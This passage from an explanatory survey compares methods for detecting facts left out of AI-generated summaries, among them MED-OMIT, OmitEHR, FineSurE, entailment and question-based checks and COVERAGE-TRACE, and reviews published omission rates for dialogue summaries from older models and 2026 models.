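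The method uses a language model, GPT-4 in the main tests, to list the facts in a conversation between doctor and patient and mark those missing from the note. Separately, the model lists up to ten possible diagnoses based on the full conversation. It then sorts the facts into those critical for reaching these diagnoses, those that are important but not critical, and the rest. The penalty for omitting a fact is 1, 0.5 or 0.1 points, respectively.

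In one example, a 49-year-old woman with a history of heart failure has been tired and dizzy, and the note leaves out five facts. It loses 1 point for omitting her low hemoglobin, a likely explanation for the tiredness, and 0.5 for omitting her slightly reduced heart function. It loses another 0.1 each for omitting that she took a trip to the Vermont mountains, that she ate two cheeseburgers along the way, and that she had no breathlessness or trouble lying flat, for a total deduction of 1.8. A doctor might well give the last of these more weight, because breathlessness when lying flat is a classic sign of worsening heart failure.

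The Vermont trip would matter a lot if the doctor suspected Lyme disease, which ticks carry. To catch facts like this, the method adds a second weight. For each possible diagnosis, the model takes the facts that support or contradict it and groups those that point to the same underlying process. Each fact in a group of *n* gets a weight of 1/*n*. Pain and swelling at the same joint both suggest inflammation, so each gets 1/2, since a doctor who reads about only one can still suspect inflammation. If eating iceberg lettuce is the only fact that points to a Listeria infection, it gets a weight of 1, even if the infection is unlikely. The penalty for omitting a fact is the larger of its two weights.

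Three doctors checked 330 of the model's judgments. They agreed with it on 80% of the decisions about whether a fact was missing and on 89.3% of the importance ratings. The second figure is probably too high, because the doctors decided for themselves whether a fact was missing but saw the model's importance rating already filled in and only had to change it if they disagreed. On another 51 facts that all three doctors rated, they gave the same importance rating 78% of the time.

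A larger problem is that MED-OMIT has the model predict how much a fact matters instead of measuring what happens without it. A direct test would remove the fact from the conversation, generate the diagnoses again and see what changed. The model bases its prediction on a list of diagnoses that it produced itself, so if the list leaves out Lyme disease, the trip to Vermont keeps its weight of 0.1. This may be what happened in the example. Facts that matter for something other than diagnosis, such as whether the patient can afford the treatment, are also likely to get low weights.

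The weights made little difference when Schumacher and colleagues compared models. Notes by GPT-4 omitted 3.7 facts on average, and those by Llama 2, an older open model, omitted 9.8. But the omitted facts were about equally important across all eight models, with an average penalty per fact between 0.62 and 0.66, so a plain count would have given nearly the same comparison. The weights are more useful within a single note, where a reviewer can use them to decide which omission to look at first.

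### Learning from past summaries

Hospitals have decades of summaries that clinicians wrote. OmitEHR, a system from Lin and colleagues, uses such summaries as a record of what clinicians considered worth including. It covers the "brief hospital course", the part of the discharge summary that narrates a patient's stay. The data come from 5,000 stays of more than a day on the internal medicine service of one large academic hospital, split into 3,500 for training, 750 for development and 750 for testing.

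For training, GPT-5-mini compared each sentence in a patient's notes with the clinician's summary and gave it one of three labels. In the researchers' example, the summary says that a patient's symptoms probably came from a flare of bronchiectasis (a chronic lung disease), pneumonia or a virus:

- 2, directly included: a sentence in the notes that names the same possible causes.
- 1, indirectly related: a sentence that says the patient has chronic bronchiectasis and has had three days of worsening breathlessness. It supports the summary's statement but adds the timing.
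- 0, not related: "All other systems reviewed and are negative."

A fairly small neural network then learns to predict whether a sentence would get a 1 or a 2, without access to any summary. It uses the sentence's wording, position and frequency, as well as the other sentences from the stay. This prediction is the sentence's salience score.

When a language model writes a new summary, OmitEHR ranks all the sentences in the patient's notes by salience and keeps the top *K*. A second language model labels each of these against the new summary on the same scale of 0 to 2. The candidate omissions are

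*O* = Top*K*(*S*; *f*_sal) ∩ { *s* in *S* : *f*_cov(*s*) = 0 },

where *S* is the set of sentences in the notes, *f*_sal is the salience score and *f*_cov is the coverage label. In words, a candidate omission is a sentence that ranks among the *K* most salient and has no counterpart in the summary.

The researchers set *K* to 100, which limits both the number of coverage checks and what the system can find. An average stay has almost 600 sentences, and about 37% of them count as salient, so over 200 salient sentences could belong in the top 100. On average the top 100 contained 52% of them. A cut-off of 200 would have captured 76%, and a cut-off of 400 would have captured 92%, but both would have required more checks. The loss is less serious than it looks, because many salient sentences only add detail to something in the summary. When the researchers retrained the network to identify only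 directly included sentences, the top 100 contained 78.5% of them. Bedi and colleagues' system, CARE, calibrates its thresholds statistically instead of using a fixed number.

The training labels are imperfect. Two clinicians labeled 300 sentences and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.647. GPT-5-mini's agreement with them was lower, at 0.454 and 0.414. Some of the disagreement came from borderline cases. In 58 cases where the clinicians agreed with each other but not with the model, a third reviewer sided with the model 26 times.

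These labels also complicate the comparison with other methods. The researchers had GPT-5-mini estimate how likely a physician would be to include each sentence, without seeing the summary. OmitEHR ranked sentences slightly better than GPT-5-mini when both were scored against GPT-5-mini's own labels (AUROC 0.828 versus 0.806). GPT-5-mini did better against the clinicians' labels for the 300 sentences (0.857 versus 0.820), although that difference could easily be chance. For directly included sentences alone, OmitEHR scored higher on both sets of labels, but only some of the differences were statistically significant.

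OmitEHR's clearest advantage is its low cost. Labeling all 5,000 stays was a one-time expense of $678. Checking a new summary takes under 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 cents, depending on which model checks coverage. Having a language model score every sentence instead costs 5.6 to 6.7 times as much, and the gap widens as records get longer.

The most informative test was a blinded review of 25 stays. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the summaries, and the researchers compared OmitEHR with a pipeline that used GPT-5-mini to score salience. Gemini 2.5 Pro also checked coverage in both pipelines. Two board-certified clinicians independently reviewed the top ten candidates from each pipeline for every summary.

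| Result of the review | OmitEHR | Language model throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions per summary that at least one clinician confirmed | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| Omissions per summary that both clinicians confirmed | 2.84 | 0.68 |
| Summaries with at least one omission that both confirmed | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |
| Top-ranked candidates that at least one clinician confirmed | 48% | 52% |

At least one clinician confirmed about 1.7 times as many omissions from OmitEHR as from the other pipeline, and both clinicians confirmed about four times as many. The two pipelines did about equally well on the first candidate alone, but OmitEHR's lead grew as the clinicians considered more of the list. GPT-5-mini is a small model, and a stronger one might have closed some of the gap. The counts in the table may also include some omissions more than once, because the system removed only identical sentences and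 hospital notes often repeat the same fact in different words.

The clinicians saw no decoys, such as sentences that the summary plainly covered, so it is unknown how often they would have confirmed a wrong candidate. They also read a model-written explanation of each sentence's context, which may have made some candidates seem more important. When both clinicians rejected a candidate from OmitEHR for the same reason, they called it unimportant in 59 cases and already covered in nine. Most of these false alarms therefore came from OmitEHR misjudging importance, even though it had been trained on thousands of stays.

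### Inherited habits

If clinicians routinely leave something out of their summaries, a system that learns from those summaries will learn to leave it out too. Suppose doctors at a hospital seldom mention that a patient cannot afford a prescribed drug. Sentences about this would be labeled 0 in the training data, so the system would learn to give them low salience scores. They would rarely reach the top 100, so the system would rarely check whether a new summary covered them. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians' summaries may not capture everything important.

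The objection applies to habits but much less to individual lapses. If one doctor forgets to mention a new blood thinner that most others would have included, the network learns from the majority. This is an advantage over using that doctor's summary as the only reference, which would make the omission part of the standard.

The blinded review can't show how much the habits matter, because the clinicians judged only sentences that the two pipelines had ranked highly. Both pipelines were also built to predict what a physician would include, so they could easily overlook the same content. Even the clinicians' labels for the 300 sentences recorded whether the content was in the original summary, not whether it should have been. A proper test would have clinicians read whole records and list the important facts before seeing any ranking. Lin and colleagues say this was beyond their budget, so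 the share of all important omissions that OmitEHR finds is unknown.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the system relies heavily on the types of content clinicians usually include and makes little use of the particular case. A simple statistical model that used only the words in each sentence reached an AUROC of 0.767. The network reached 0.825 when it scored each sentence separately, and only 0.828 when it also used the other sentences from the stay. A network like this would probably give the trip to Vermont about the same low score whether the patient had a broken wrist or an unexplained rash.

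MED-OMIT is designed for that case. It needs no past summaries and could flag a fact that no clinician has written down, provided the model generates the diagnosis that makes the fact matter. But it covers only facts that bear on diagnosis, and the doctors who checked it could see the model's importance ratings. There is better evidence that clinicians care about the omissions OmitEHR finds. The two methods should miss different facts, which is a reason to use both where the extra false alarms are tolerable. Lin and colleagues did not run MED-OMIT on their records, so it isn't clear how much it would add to OmitEHR.

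The company with the new backup system would face the same choice. If its technicians had rarely tried restoring files in earlier tests, its old summaries would contain a lot about price and completed backups and almost nothing about restores. A network trained on those summaries would probably rank the failed restore low. A model asked which facts could change the decision to buy would have a good chance of identifying that failure if it understood what the manager needed backups for.

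## Checking whether the summary covers each expected fact

Suppose the company settles on the first six facts of the backup report as its key facts. A checker then takes each fact and decides whether the summary expresses it in any wording. The backup summary covers the length of the test, the completed backups and the lower price, so its completeness is 3/6, or 50%. *FineSurE* writes the calculation as

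completeness = |{ *k* : (*k*, *s*) ∈ *E* }| / |*K*|,

where *K* is the list of key facts and *E* holds every pair of a key fact *k* and a summary sentence *s* from which a reader could infer it. The vertical bars count items, so a fact that matches two sentences still counts once.

The same method also scores faithfulness, the share of the summary's sentences without a factual error, and conciseness, the share that match at least one key fact. The source supports both sentences of the backup summary, and each matches a key fact. One of them also mentions ease of use, which is not on the list, but the sentence still counts because it includes the price. The summary therefore gets 100% for both faithfulness and conciseness, and only the completeness score shows a problem.

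Plain completeness counts every key fact equally. Mentioning the lost billing records would raise the score by one sixth, and so would mentioning that the vendor has given no date for the fix. If the company weights the six facts 1, 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, the covered facts add up to 3 out of 10, and the score drops to 30%.

Counting every fact equally matters more once developers train models on the score. In *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking*, Liu, Ding and Henao (2026) trained three open models to write summaries that score well on FineSurE's completeness and conciseness. The two goals conflict because covering more facts usually takes more words, so the user specifies in the prompt which to favor. This training doesn't teach a model to favor including the billing records over the length of the test. The model could also learn any systematic mistake in the check for whether a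 fact is present.

### Counting shared words

The cheapest check counts words. ROUGE-1, the simplest of a family of scores that researchers have used since 2004, can report the share of a reference summary's words that also appear in the model's summary. Applying the same count to one key fact, "Four of five trial restores worked", shows what goes wrong:

| Sentence in a summary | Words shared with the key fact | Does it cover the fact? |
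|---|---|---|
| Technicians recovered the files in 4 out of 5 attempts. | 1 of 6 | Yes, in other words |
| Trial restores worked. | 3 of 6 | No, the number is gone |
| Of five trial restores, one failed. | 4 of 6 | Yes, by implication |
| None of the five trial restores worked. | 5 of 6 | No, it is false |

The false sentence shares the most words with the fact, and the accurate paraphrase shares the fewest.

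Deutsch and Roth (2020), in *Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality*, measured how much this problem affects real scores. They used news summaries in which experts had marked the phrases that express the same fact. On average, words in these phrases contributed only 25% of a summary's ROUGE-1 score and 15% of its BERTScore, which matches words by meaning instead of spelling. Most of the matches were between topic words or common words such as "the". A summary about the right subject can therefore score well while leaving out what happened.

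Counting the words a summary shares with the reference is still somewhat useful for comparing summaries, because summaries with more of the right facts tend to share more words. In FineSurE's tests, ROUGE-1 correlated at 0.484 with people's completeness scores. But a reviewer can't tell from a low score which fact is missing.

### Entailment and questions

A text entails a statement if someone who accepts the text would conclude that the statement is true. Researchers have trained models to classify whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. A checker can use such a model to look for hallucinations by checking whether the source entails each sentence of the summary, and for omissions by checking whether the summary entails each key fact.

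Zhang and Bansal (2021), in *Finding a Balanced Degree of Automation for Summary Evaluation*, used this test to replace the human judge in the Pyramid method. Their score is

Σ *w*ⱼ · *p*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ,

where *w*ⱼ is the weight of fact *j* and *p*ⱼ is the model's verdict on whether the summary entails it, either 0 or 1 or a probability in between. With yes-or-no verdicts, the backup summary gets 3/10 again. With probabilities of 0.95 for the covered facts and 0.1 for the missing ones, it gets 0.355, so a summary can earn a little credit for facts it does not contain.

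An entailment model's scores match human scores more closely after it is trained on people's judgments of whether particular facts are present in summaries. On one collection of news summaries, the model's scores without this training had a correlation of 0.62 with the human Pyramid scores, the same as ROUGE-1. Training raised this to 0.77. The benefit extended to a second collection, where a model trained only on the first reached 0.61 and ROUGE-1 reached 0.53.

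A checker can ask questions instead of testing statements, as Deutsch, Bedrax-Weiss and Roth (2020) did in *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality*. A program picks out noun phrases in a human-written reference summary, and a model writes a question that each phrase answers. A second model then tries to answer the questions from the summary under test, or reports that it can't. The program compares the answers with the original phrases. For the backup report, one question might be "What did the failed restore lose?" The backup summary doesn't answer it, so the checker counts the loss as omitted.

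The researchers wrote 801 questions by hand to see how much this approach could cover. Questions about all the noun phrases covered 91% of the facts that human judges had marked in the same reference summaries, and questions about names alone covered 57%. The weak points were answering the questions and comparing the answers. A program that looks for an exact match rejects "4 out of 5" when the expected answer is "four of five". In Zhang and Bansal's tests on the second collection, the question method's scores correlated with human scores at 0.38 at most, lower than ROUGE-1's did.

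Those results come from models of 2020 and 2021, and language models have since become much better at both tasks. The questions can also miss details within a noun phrase. In the sentence "A Turkish novelist was arrested", the noun phrase is "a Turkish novelist" and the question is "Who was arrested?" There is no question about the novelist's nationality, so a summary that leaves it out can get partial credit without anyone noticing the omission.

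### Giving a language model the whole list

FineSurE gives a language model the full list of key facts together with the summary. For each fact, the model outputs yes or no for whether the summary covers it, and lists the summary sentences that support a yes. A reviewer can check a yes by reading those sentences, but has to read the whole summary to check a no.

The main test used REALSumm, a collection of 2,500 news summaries written by 25 systems, with key facts written by people. GPT-4's verdicts agreed with the human ones at 0.65, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Three human judges had agreed with one another at 0.66, so the model was probably about as reliable as a human judge on this material. The completeness scores correlated at 0.688 with the human scores. This fell to 0.571 when GPT-4 also wrote the list of facts, so the method's success depended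 partly on having a good list.

A competing method, G-Eval, uses GPT-4 to give overall ratings, which had a correlation of only 0.314 with human completeness scores. That comparison is somewhat unfair because it used G-Eval's ratings for coherence. However, versions of G-Eval adapted to rate completeness also did worse than FineSurE.

Overall ratings can hide how much summaries leave out and how widely they differ in what they keep. Fahimi and colleagues compared overall completeness ratings with coverage of listed facts, using eight models' summaries of 445 contracts. A model judge's average ratings ranged from 0.71 to 0.89 out of 1, but the summaries covered only 6% to 20% of the listed facts. The lists were long and detailed, so low coverage was partly a sign of good summarizing.

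The overall ratings also mixed two kinds of error, omission and hallucination. When five models had to compress several related documents into 100 words, the judge's ratings for freedom from hallucination fell by about five points out of ten. Fahimi and colleagues attribute the drop to the judge treating omitted details as fabrications.

### Comparing the approaches

Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, tested three ways of finding missing facts with the same set of modern language models. The first split both the answer and its sources into single statements and checked which ones entailed which. The second answered a set of questions from each text and compared the results. The third gave a model the answer and its sources and asked it to list the covered and missing facts. The researchers tested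 these methods on answers based on texts that contradict each other, and they knew which of the texts each answer reflected.

The researchers checked the output for 50 answers by hand. The entailment method was fully correct in 48% of cases, the question method in 66% and the direct method in 88%. These figures probably exaggerate the direct method's lead, because the other two methods break texts into smaller pieces and so have more chances to make a mistake, and a single mistake was enough to fail. But the entailment method also did worst in the automatic tests, with every model the researchers tried.

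The likely reason is that this version of entailment compares two statements at a time, without their context. Suppose a summary says, "The technicians tried five restores. Four of them worked." Together these sentences cover the key fact about restores, but neither does alone, and the method counts a fact as covered only if a single statement is enough. Zhang and Bansal avoided this problem by testing each fact against the whole summary.

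Comparing pairs is also expensive. With *a* statements from the summary and *b* relevant statements from the source, the method makes

2*ab* + *b*(*b* − 1)

comparisons. That is 78 for the four statements in the backup summary and six key facts, but 113,700 for 40 statements and 300 facts. The second term comes from comparing the source's statements with one another. This does have a use, because it shows when several missing facts would need only one addition. Adding that a failed restore lost two days of billing records would also tell the manager that a restore had failed.

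When the source texts were long, the direct method sometimes failed to match a fact with the same fact in different words. The question method handled paraphrase better because differently worded texts usually gave the same answer. Its results also depended less on which model ran it.

The methods also differ in their absolute scores. When the researchers applied the best version of each to answers by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, average completeness was 0.71 with the question method and 0.83 with the direct method. The question method probably gave lower scores because it divided the sources into more facts. Readers therefore need to know which method produced a completeness score to interpret it.

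### Lost qualifiers and implied facts

The size of the facts also affects how a check treats a summary that keeps only part of one. "Trial restores worked" keeps part of "Four of five trial restores worked", but a yes-or-no check has to mark the fact as either present or missing. Splitting the fact into "There were five trial restores" and "One trial restore failed" would show which part is missing, but it would also change the score. With seven key facts instead of six, the backup summary's completeness would fall from 3/6 to 3/7, even though the summary is the same.

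Software can do a poor job of splitting a sentence into facts. For a news sentence about the footballer Wesley Sneijder joining Nice on a free transfer, people listed five facts, including that Sneijder comes from the Netherlands and plays in midfield. A program that built its units around verbs found only two, both about the move. Across 100 one-sentence summaries like this, the correlation between Zhang and Bansal's scores and human scores was 0.74 with the human facts and 0.51 with the program's.

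When a summary only implies a fact, someone has to decide how much inference to allow. If the backup summary said that the cost had fallen from $9,000 to $6,000, most people would agree that it covered "a third less", although the reader has to do the arithmetic. Dejl and colleagues found that their models were unreliable at comparing quantities in different units, such as hours and days, so they gave the models a conversion tool.

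A judge that infers too much from a summary can miss an omission. It might conclude from "all nightly backups ran" that the company could recover its files, which is the mistake the manager is likely to make. Fahimi and colleagues' instructions allowed more inference for questions than for facts. A question counted as answered if the summary gave enough information to answer it, but a fact counted as covered only if the summary conveyed it. Their contract summaries answered 9% to 28% of the questions and covered 6% to 20% of the facts, although the questions and facts also differed in content. The stricter rule seems safer for finding omissions, though it produces more false alarms.

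### Changing the source instead

Karkehabadi and colleagues' method, COVERAGE-TRACE, changes the fact in the source and measures whether the summary still fits, rather than searching the summary for the fact. Suppose someone edits the technicians' report to say that two of five trial restores worked. A summary that mentions four successful restores now fits the report less well. The backup summary never mentions restores, so it fits the edited report about as well as it fit the original.

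The method measures fit with a language model's probabilities. The model reads the source and an instruction to write a faithful summary. Instead of writing one, it goes through the existing summary and assigns each token a probability, given the source and the earlier tokens. The average of the logarithms is

ℓ(*S* | *X*) = (1/*T*) Σₜ log *p*(*s*ₜ | *X*, *s*₁, …, *s*ₜ₋₁),

where *X* is the source, *S* is the summary, *T* is its number of tokens and *s*ₜ is the token at position *t*. If *X*′ is the source with the fact changed, the effect of the change is

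Δ = ℓ(*S* | *X*) − ℓ(*S* | *X*′).

A clearly positive Δ means the summary has become less likely, which suggests that it depends on the fact. A Δ near zero suggests an omission. The method averages Δ over one to three different replacements and reverses the sign, so a higher score means a more probable omission. Δ values look small because they are averages per token. For a summary of 50 tokens, a Δ of 0.08 means the whole summary has become about 55 times less likely.

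To test this, the researchers built 80 pairs of summaries from QMSum, a collection of meeting transcripts with human-written summaries. Each pair had an original summary and a copy with one fact removed or blurred. The facts included 24 reasons for decisions, 24 qualifications and 20 quantities, and the other 12 concerned times, causes or comparisons. In one pair, the original says that "nearly three quarters" of primary schools were doing well, and the copy says "a large share". The researchers replaced "three quarters" in the transcript with two thirds, one half and one third.

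Four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters served as the scorer. Their AUROC ranged from 0.764 to 0.825, and the best alternative that used only the text, an entailment model, reached 0.640. With the best scorer, Falcon-7B, the original summary reacted more strongly than its copy in 72 of the 80 pairs.

The alternatives were fairly weak. Several were the researchers' own adaptations of published methods, and none used a leading language model. A strong model asked whether a summary states the share of schools would probably notice that "a large share" doesn't specify it. So the comparison shows that a small model's probabilities contain useful information, but not that tracing is better than a good direct check.

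### What the signal responds to

A summary might become less likely after any disturbance to the source, whether or not the edit concerns the fact in question. To rule this out, Karkehabadi and colleagues tried other edits:

| Edit to the source | AUROC across the four models |
|---|---|
| Replace the fact, averaged over up to three versions | 0.764–0.825 |
| Replace the fact once | 0.713–0.779 |
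| Delete the fact | 0.731–0.787 |
| Use a replacement meant for another pair | 0.533–0.553 |
| Delete an unrelated passage | 0.493–0.527 |
| Replace the fact once, minus the effect of a paraphrase | 0.591–0.624 |

Edits unrelated to the fact gave results close to chance, so the signal comes from the part of the source that states the fact. Deleting the fact worked about as well as replacing it once, and is easier because it doesn't require a plausible alternative.

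The last row tests whether the model responds to the fact or only to its wording. The researchers reworded the passage without changing its meaning, for instance by replacing "simple" with "straightforward". They measured how much this lowered the summary's likelihood and subtracted that drop from the effect of changing the fact. The subtraction removed most of the method's advantage over chance. It would have changed little if the method responded only to meaning, because a paraphrase would then have almost no effect.

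This is probably because a language model assigns higher probability to summaries that reuse words from the source. If a paraphrase of the source replaces the word "simple", a summary containing that word becomes less likely, even if the new word means the same. The summary with the fact removed usually lacks the word too, so its probability changes less. Paraphrasing the source can therefore affect the two summaries' probabilities differently, regardless of whether the fact is true.

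The schools example supports the same conclusion. The speaker in the transcript says "7 in 10—nearly three quarters", and the replacements changed only "nearly three quarters". The edited source still gave roughly the right share, but the replacements affected the two summaries differently.

The adjusted scores of 0.591 to 0.624 are still above chance but no better than the entailment model's 0.640. They may understate the response to meaning, because subtracting a second noisy measurement adds noise, and because a program wrote the paraphrases, so some may have changed the meaning slightly. The adjusted scores also cover only 76 of the 80 pairs, but leaving out four could hardly explain so large a drop.

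The method should work best on summaries that stay close to the source's wording, because it could flag an accurately paraphrased fact as omitted. Paraphrase complicates most coverage checks, but with this method it affects the source as well as the summary.

The test set has other weaknesses. An automated check found construction errors in 12 of the 80 pairs, such as an edit that left a second mention of the fact unchanged. Excluding these pairs barely changed the scores, which were then 0.749 to 0.821. Another 16 pairs needed human review. One pair only replaces "the internet" with "online access", which many people would not count as an omission. Many of the other copies replace a precise expression with a vague one, so the results mainly concern lost detail. Omissions of whole topics, such as the restores missing from the backup summary, may be easier or harder to detect.

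The method did best on quantities, with an AUROC of 0.888 for a single replacement, and less well on reasons for decisions, at 0.719. It can still miss a lost number. When a copy said "several years" instead of "two years", the method failed to rank the two summaries correctly, whether it replaced or deleted the figure in the source.

COVERAGE-TRACE also needs a list of facts, the place where each occurs in the source, and access to a model's token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. Checking six facts with three replacements each takes 19 readings of the source and summary, one for the original and 18 for the edited versions, which is practical for a short report. The tests used excerpts of at most 3,500 characters, so it is unclear how reliable the signal is in a long hospital record.

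### Embedding density

*Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries* (Oukelmoun et al., 2025) proposes a method that needs less computation and no list of facts. It represents text as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar meanings close together. It then uses density estimation, which measures how crowded each region is, to look for signs that the summary omits part of the source.

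An English version scored 0.501 on Karkehabadi and colleagues' pairs, which is chance level. The pairs come from meetings, so the score is weak evidence about medical summaries, but it is not surprising. In one pair, the copy replaces "titanium" with "lighter alloy", which has a similar meaning. A method that looks for content with nothing similar nearby is more likely to detect that a summary never mentions restores than that it omits how many failed.

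## How often summaries of dialogues, news, books and medical records leave things out

Published omission rates range from a few percent to around 90%, partly because researchers count different things. They may report the share of summaries with at least one omission, the share of expected facts missing from a summary, or the share of source sentences that contain an omitted fact. The backup summary, for example, lacks three of the company's six key facts. The first method gives a rate of 100%, because the only summary counted has an omission, and the second gives 50%. If the technicians' full report had 60 sentences and each missing fact took up one of them, the third would give 5%.

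### Older dialogue summaries

Zou and colleagues counted flawed summaries. Their dataset, OLDS (Omission Labels for Dialogue Summarization), combines five existing collections of dialogues that come with human-written summaries:

- SAMSum: online chats that linguists wrote to resemble real ones
- DialogSum: spoken conversations about daily life
- EmailSum: email threads
- QMSum: parts of meetings, each with a question to answer
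- TweetSumm: customer service exchanges

The researchers trained six models on these collections and had them write new summaries. The models were two sizes of BART, two of T5, one of Pegasus, and a transformer with no earlier training on general text. All six are far weaker than the models people use now, so the omission rates are out of date, but the labeling method is a good example of what counting omissions automatically requires.

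A program labels the omissions in three steps:

1. It builds the sets G and C by finding the lines of dialogue that together share the most words with the reference summary and with the model's summary, respectively.
2. It compares the lines in G with both summaries word by word, ignoring very common words. If a line shares a word with the reference and the model's summary lacks that word, the line counts as an omission.
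3. If several lines have lost the same words, it keeps only the first.

The chat about Karen's psychologist friend comes from SAMSum. Adam and Karen are discussing their friend May, and according to the reference summary, both are worried that she suffers from depression. In BART's summary, May is depressed and doesn't want to see a specialist. This summary omits the words "psychologist", "Adam" and "worried", so the program labels the third line of the chat, where Adam admits worrying about May, and the fifteenth, where Karen mentions her psychologist friend. Because this friend appears in both summaries, the fifteenth line is in both G and C, and comparing the two sets would have missed it. Without "worried", BART's summary also presents May's depression as a fact, although Karen says only that it might be real.

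The researchers also measure how much a summary has lost. For each line *u*, let *W*ᵤᴳ be the set of words that the line shares with the reference, and *W*ᵤ the words in that set that the model's summary lacks. Then

omission rate = Σ |*W*ᵤ| / Σ |*W*ᵤᴳ|,

where the first sum runs over the omitted lines and the second over all the lines in G.

In another chat, Hector tells his friends that he is canceling a party because Yuri's rabbit, Nivea, has died. A model's summary mentions the rabbit but not the party. The summary omits seven of about two dozen words, an omission rate of just under 30%. "Party" is only one of the seven, although the cancellation is the reason for the conversation. Another is "call", which counts because the reference says that Hector had to "call off" the party and someone in the chat asks whether to call Yuri. The summary also says that Hector will let people know when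 Nivea feels better, an error that doesn't affect the omission rate.

Three people with a background in language processing checked the labels for 200 summaries from each collection. They had to reject a set of labels if it missed one important line or included one redundant one, and they accepted 95.4% of the sets. Acceptance ranged from 91.2% for the online chats to 98.5% for the meetings. These rates are high for a program that only matches words, though the reviewers could see its labels while judging them. They also checked the labels against the reference summary, so their approval doesn't mean that the reference contained the right facts.

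In every dialogue collection, at least 70% of the summaries from the five pretrained models had an omission. The figure was close to 90% for meetings and customer service, and the model without pretraining did worse in every collection. A summary counts as having an omission if it leaves out even one word, so the percentages include many small losses. The omitted lines were scattered over the whole dialogue, so a reviewer could not save time by checking only the beginning or the end.

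Summaries with higher omission rates had lower ROUGE-1 scores, with correlations between −0.41 and −0.57. The omission rate and the ROUGE-1 score both come from matching words against the same reference, which makes the correlation less informative.

### Finding and restoring omitted lines

Zou and colleagues then trained three kinds of detector to find the omitted lines without seeing the reference. The first reads the summary with one line of dialogue and predicts whether that line was omitted. The second reads the summary with the whole dialogue and labels every line as omitted or not. The third reads the same text but picks out omitted lines one at a time, taking its earlier picks into account. The table gives the scores for the versions built on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019.

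| Detector (F1 out of 100) | Chats | Spoken conversations | Emails | Meetings | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line at a time | 42.9 | 41.4 | 49.1 | 37.5 | 45.1 |
| Whole dialogue, every line marked | 47.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 41.4 | 48.6 |
| Whole dialogue, one pick after another | 45.9 | 44.8 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 49.6 |

Reading the whole dialogue helped a little. Meetings were the hardest, probably because they are long and only 8% of their lines were omissions, compared with about a quarter in emails.

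The detectors also did worse on better summaries. On the chats, the best detector had an F1 of 55.9 for summaries by the model without pretraining, but only 38.4 for summaries by the larger BART model. Part of this drop is arithmetic, because precision falls when omissions are rarer. The share of omitted words that the detector found fell much less, from 67% to 61%. Still, the omissions that remain in a good summary seem harder to find, perhaps because a good model has already included the obvious facts.

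Detectors trained on one kind of dialogue often worked poorly on another. A detector trained on meetings found 53% of the omitted words in other meetings, while one trained on customer service found 15% of them. The exception was the detector trained on chats, the largest collection, which did better on emails than the detector trained on emails.

To test whether knowing the omissions would help, the researchers gave a model its first summary, the omitted lines and the rest of the dialogue, and asked for a revision. These revisions scored much higher than revisions made from the dialogue alone. On the chats and spoken conversations, the small T5 model's revisions using the omitted lines scored higher than the large BART model's first summaries.

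This is the most that such help could achieve, because the labels came from the same reference summary that the researchers used to score the revisions, which gave the model a strong hint about what the reference contained. When the labels were imperfect, wrongly marking lines as omissions hurt the revisions more than leaving real omissions unmarked. A detector that feeds an automatic repair step should therefore avoid false alarms, even if it misses more omissions.

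### Conversations in 2026

The best evidence on dialogue for current models comes from Zhou and colleagues, who had 28 models each summarize 1,800 conversations. They measured completeness, the share of key facts on the list drafted by Gemini 3 Pro that a summary covered, rather than counting flawed summaries. Average completeness ranged from 42.2% for GLM-4-9B-Chat, a small open model, to 81.7% for GPT-5. The table compares these two with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

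| Type of conversation | Average length (tokens) | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | GLM-4-9B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily life | 215 | 81.8% | 74.1% | 61.8% |
| Customer service | 266 | 91.1% | 80.2% | 64.7% |
| Medical consultations | 1,074 | 91.2% | 73.7% | 50.7% |
| Broadcast interviews | 1,683 | 70.1% | 50.4% | 36.7% |
| Meetings | 10,261 | 80.7% | 36.5% | 19.2% |
| Film and television scripts | 12,868 | 75.1% | 42.5% | 20.1% |

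Weaker models left out most of the key facts when summarizing long conversations. GPT-5 did much better on these. Its lowest score was for broadcast interviews, which are a sixth as long as the meetings, so length is not the only difficulty. A medical consultation or customer service complaint has a fairly obvious purpose, which makes it easier to predict what belongs on a list of key facts. An interview may cover several subjects without leading to any decision, so a summary could reasonably include different facts from those on the list.

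A check for false statements would not have revealed these differences. The researchers also measured faithfulness, which they defined as the share of a summary's statements that the conversation supports. GPT-5 scored 96.4% and GPT-4o scored 96.3%, although GPT-5 covered 22 percentage points more of the key facts. In GPT-4o's summaries of meetings, 97.6% of the statements were supported, but nearly two thirds of the key facts were missing. Summaries of conversations about daily life were fairly complete but contained more unsupported statements than summaries of any other type of conversation.

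Models that reason before answering omitted less. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons, covered 71.7% of the key facts, while DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't, covered 60.1%. Most of the gain came from long texts. R1 covered 53.9% for meetings, compared with V3's 34.2%, but for daily life the gap was only 86.4% to 82.1%. Reasoning did not reduce false statements, and R1's faithfulness was half a point lower than V3's. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the reasoning version of GLM-4.6 produced far more reasoning text than GPT-5 but covered fewer facts.

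DeepSeek-V3.2 judged whether each summary covered each key fact. Its verdicts agreed closely with those of human annotators on 1,871 test cases (a macro F1 of 0.958), and the ranking of the 28 models changed little with two other judges. It is less certain whether the key facts were the right ones. Gemini 3 Pro later picked them as important, but the models were told only to "Summarize the above conversation", with no reader, purpose or length given, so some of the missing facts may be sensible cuts.

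The 70% figure for the older models is the share of summaries with at least one omission, while the 18% figure for GPT-5 is the share of key facts left out. An average conversation in the newer study has about 15 key facts, so a summary with 82% completeness lacks nearly three of them. If Zhou and colleagues had counted every summary with at least one missing fact, most of GPT-5's summaries would probably have counted as flawed too. The models have certainly improved, but the two studies don't show by how much.

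### News

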